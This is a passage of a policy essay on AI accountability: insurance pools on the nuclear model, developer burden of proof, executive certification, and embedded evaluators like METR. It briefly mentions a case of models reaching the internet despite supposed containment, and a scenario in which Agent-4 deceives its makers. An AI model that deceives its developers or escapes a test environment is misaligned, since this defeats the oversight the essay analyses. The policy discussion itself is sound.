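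Each nuclear operator has money at stake in its competitors' safety. If OpenAI and Anthropic likewise had to help pay for each other's accidents, each might want to inspect the other's test environments. An insurer would also have a reason to check a company's precautions before an accident, when courts usually have no case to hear.

But Congress passed the Act because private insurers would not cover the full cost of a nuclear accident and companies would not build reactors without a limit on their liability. The Act still limits their liability, and Congress would have to decide what to do about any costs above the limit. The Fukushima accident in Japan has cost roughly ten times as much as the American pool could pay. An AI law that copied this arrangement could help companies take risks they could not otherwise afford.

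An insurer never has to pay a claim for human extinction, so it has no financial reason to charge more for a model that might cause it. Compulsory insurance could cover some of the unpaid compensation after a disaster that people survive and provide some of the inspections missing before it, but it cannot replace a public limit on the risk of extinction.

### Proof and signatures

Someone harmed by an AI system usually has to prove that the company was at fault, often from records that the company holds. If developers had to prove safety beforehand, as Häggström and Saunders want, any gap in the evidence would count against the developer, so developers would have reason to investigate risks and disclose what they found. A regulator with the power to block a model could also make its decision while delay could still prevent harm.

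The regulator would still get much of its evidence from the company, and honest companies can be wrong. Before the 2026 tests, Anthropic believed its models had no internet access and could have honestly told a regulator so, which means someone else would have needed to check the connection.

Personal liability could make executives check more carefully. After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 required chief executives to certify their companies' accounts. An executive who wilfully certifies a false report can go to prison for up to 20 years. A similar law could require AI executives to certify that test environments are sealed and that the board has seen every serious warning from the company's researchers.

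A signature reduces the problem of many hands because one named person has to answer for the statement. An executive might fear prison even if the company could not pay its debts, since bankruptcy does not cancel a prison sentence. But neither 20 years in prison nor any sum of money can match millions of deaths. The threat of prison is most useful against lying to a regulator, which a court can punish before any disaster happens. The threat might also drive cautious people out of the job and leave it to those who worry less about signing.

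### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators working inside a company could supply facts that neither the public nor a court would otherwise have. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR employee-level access to its systems in October 2026. Amodei says the White House accord encouraged other companies to do much the same.

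An earlier review shows why the terms matter. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto the review or remove any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR's three reviewers did not change their conclusions, but readers had to rely on the company's restraint. METR had agreed to that review before it received its new access, and it expects different terms in future.

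Embedded evaluators are the best of these remedies for Bovens's first step, because they can discover a danger while people still have time to act. They could reduce outsiders' reliance on a company's own account, but they cannot replace a forum with the power to impose consequences. An evaluator inside OpenBrain might have told Congress, before the committee voted, that Agent-4 was probably deceiving its makers. Congress would still have needed the legal power to overrule the committee and the will to use it in time.
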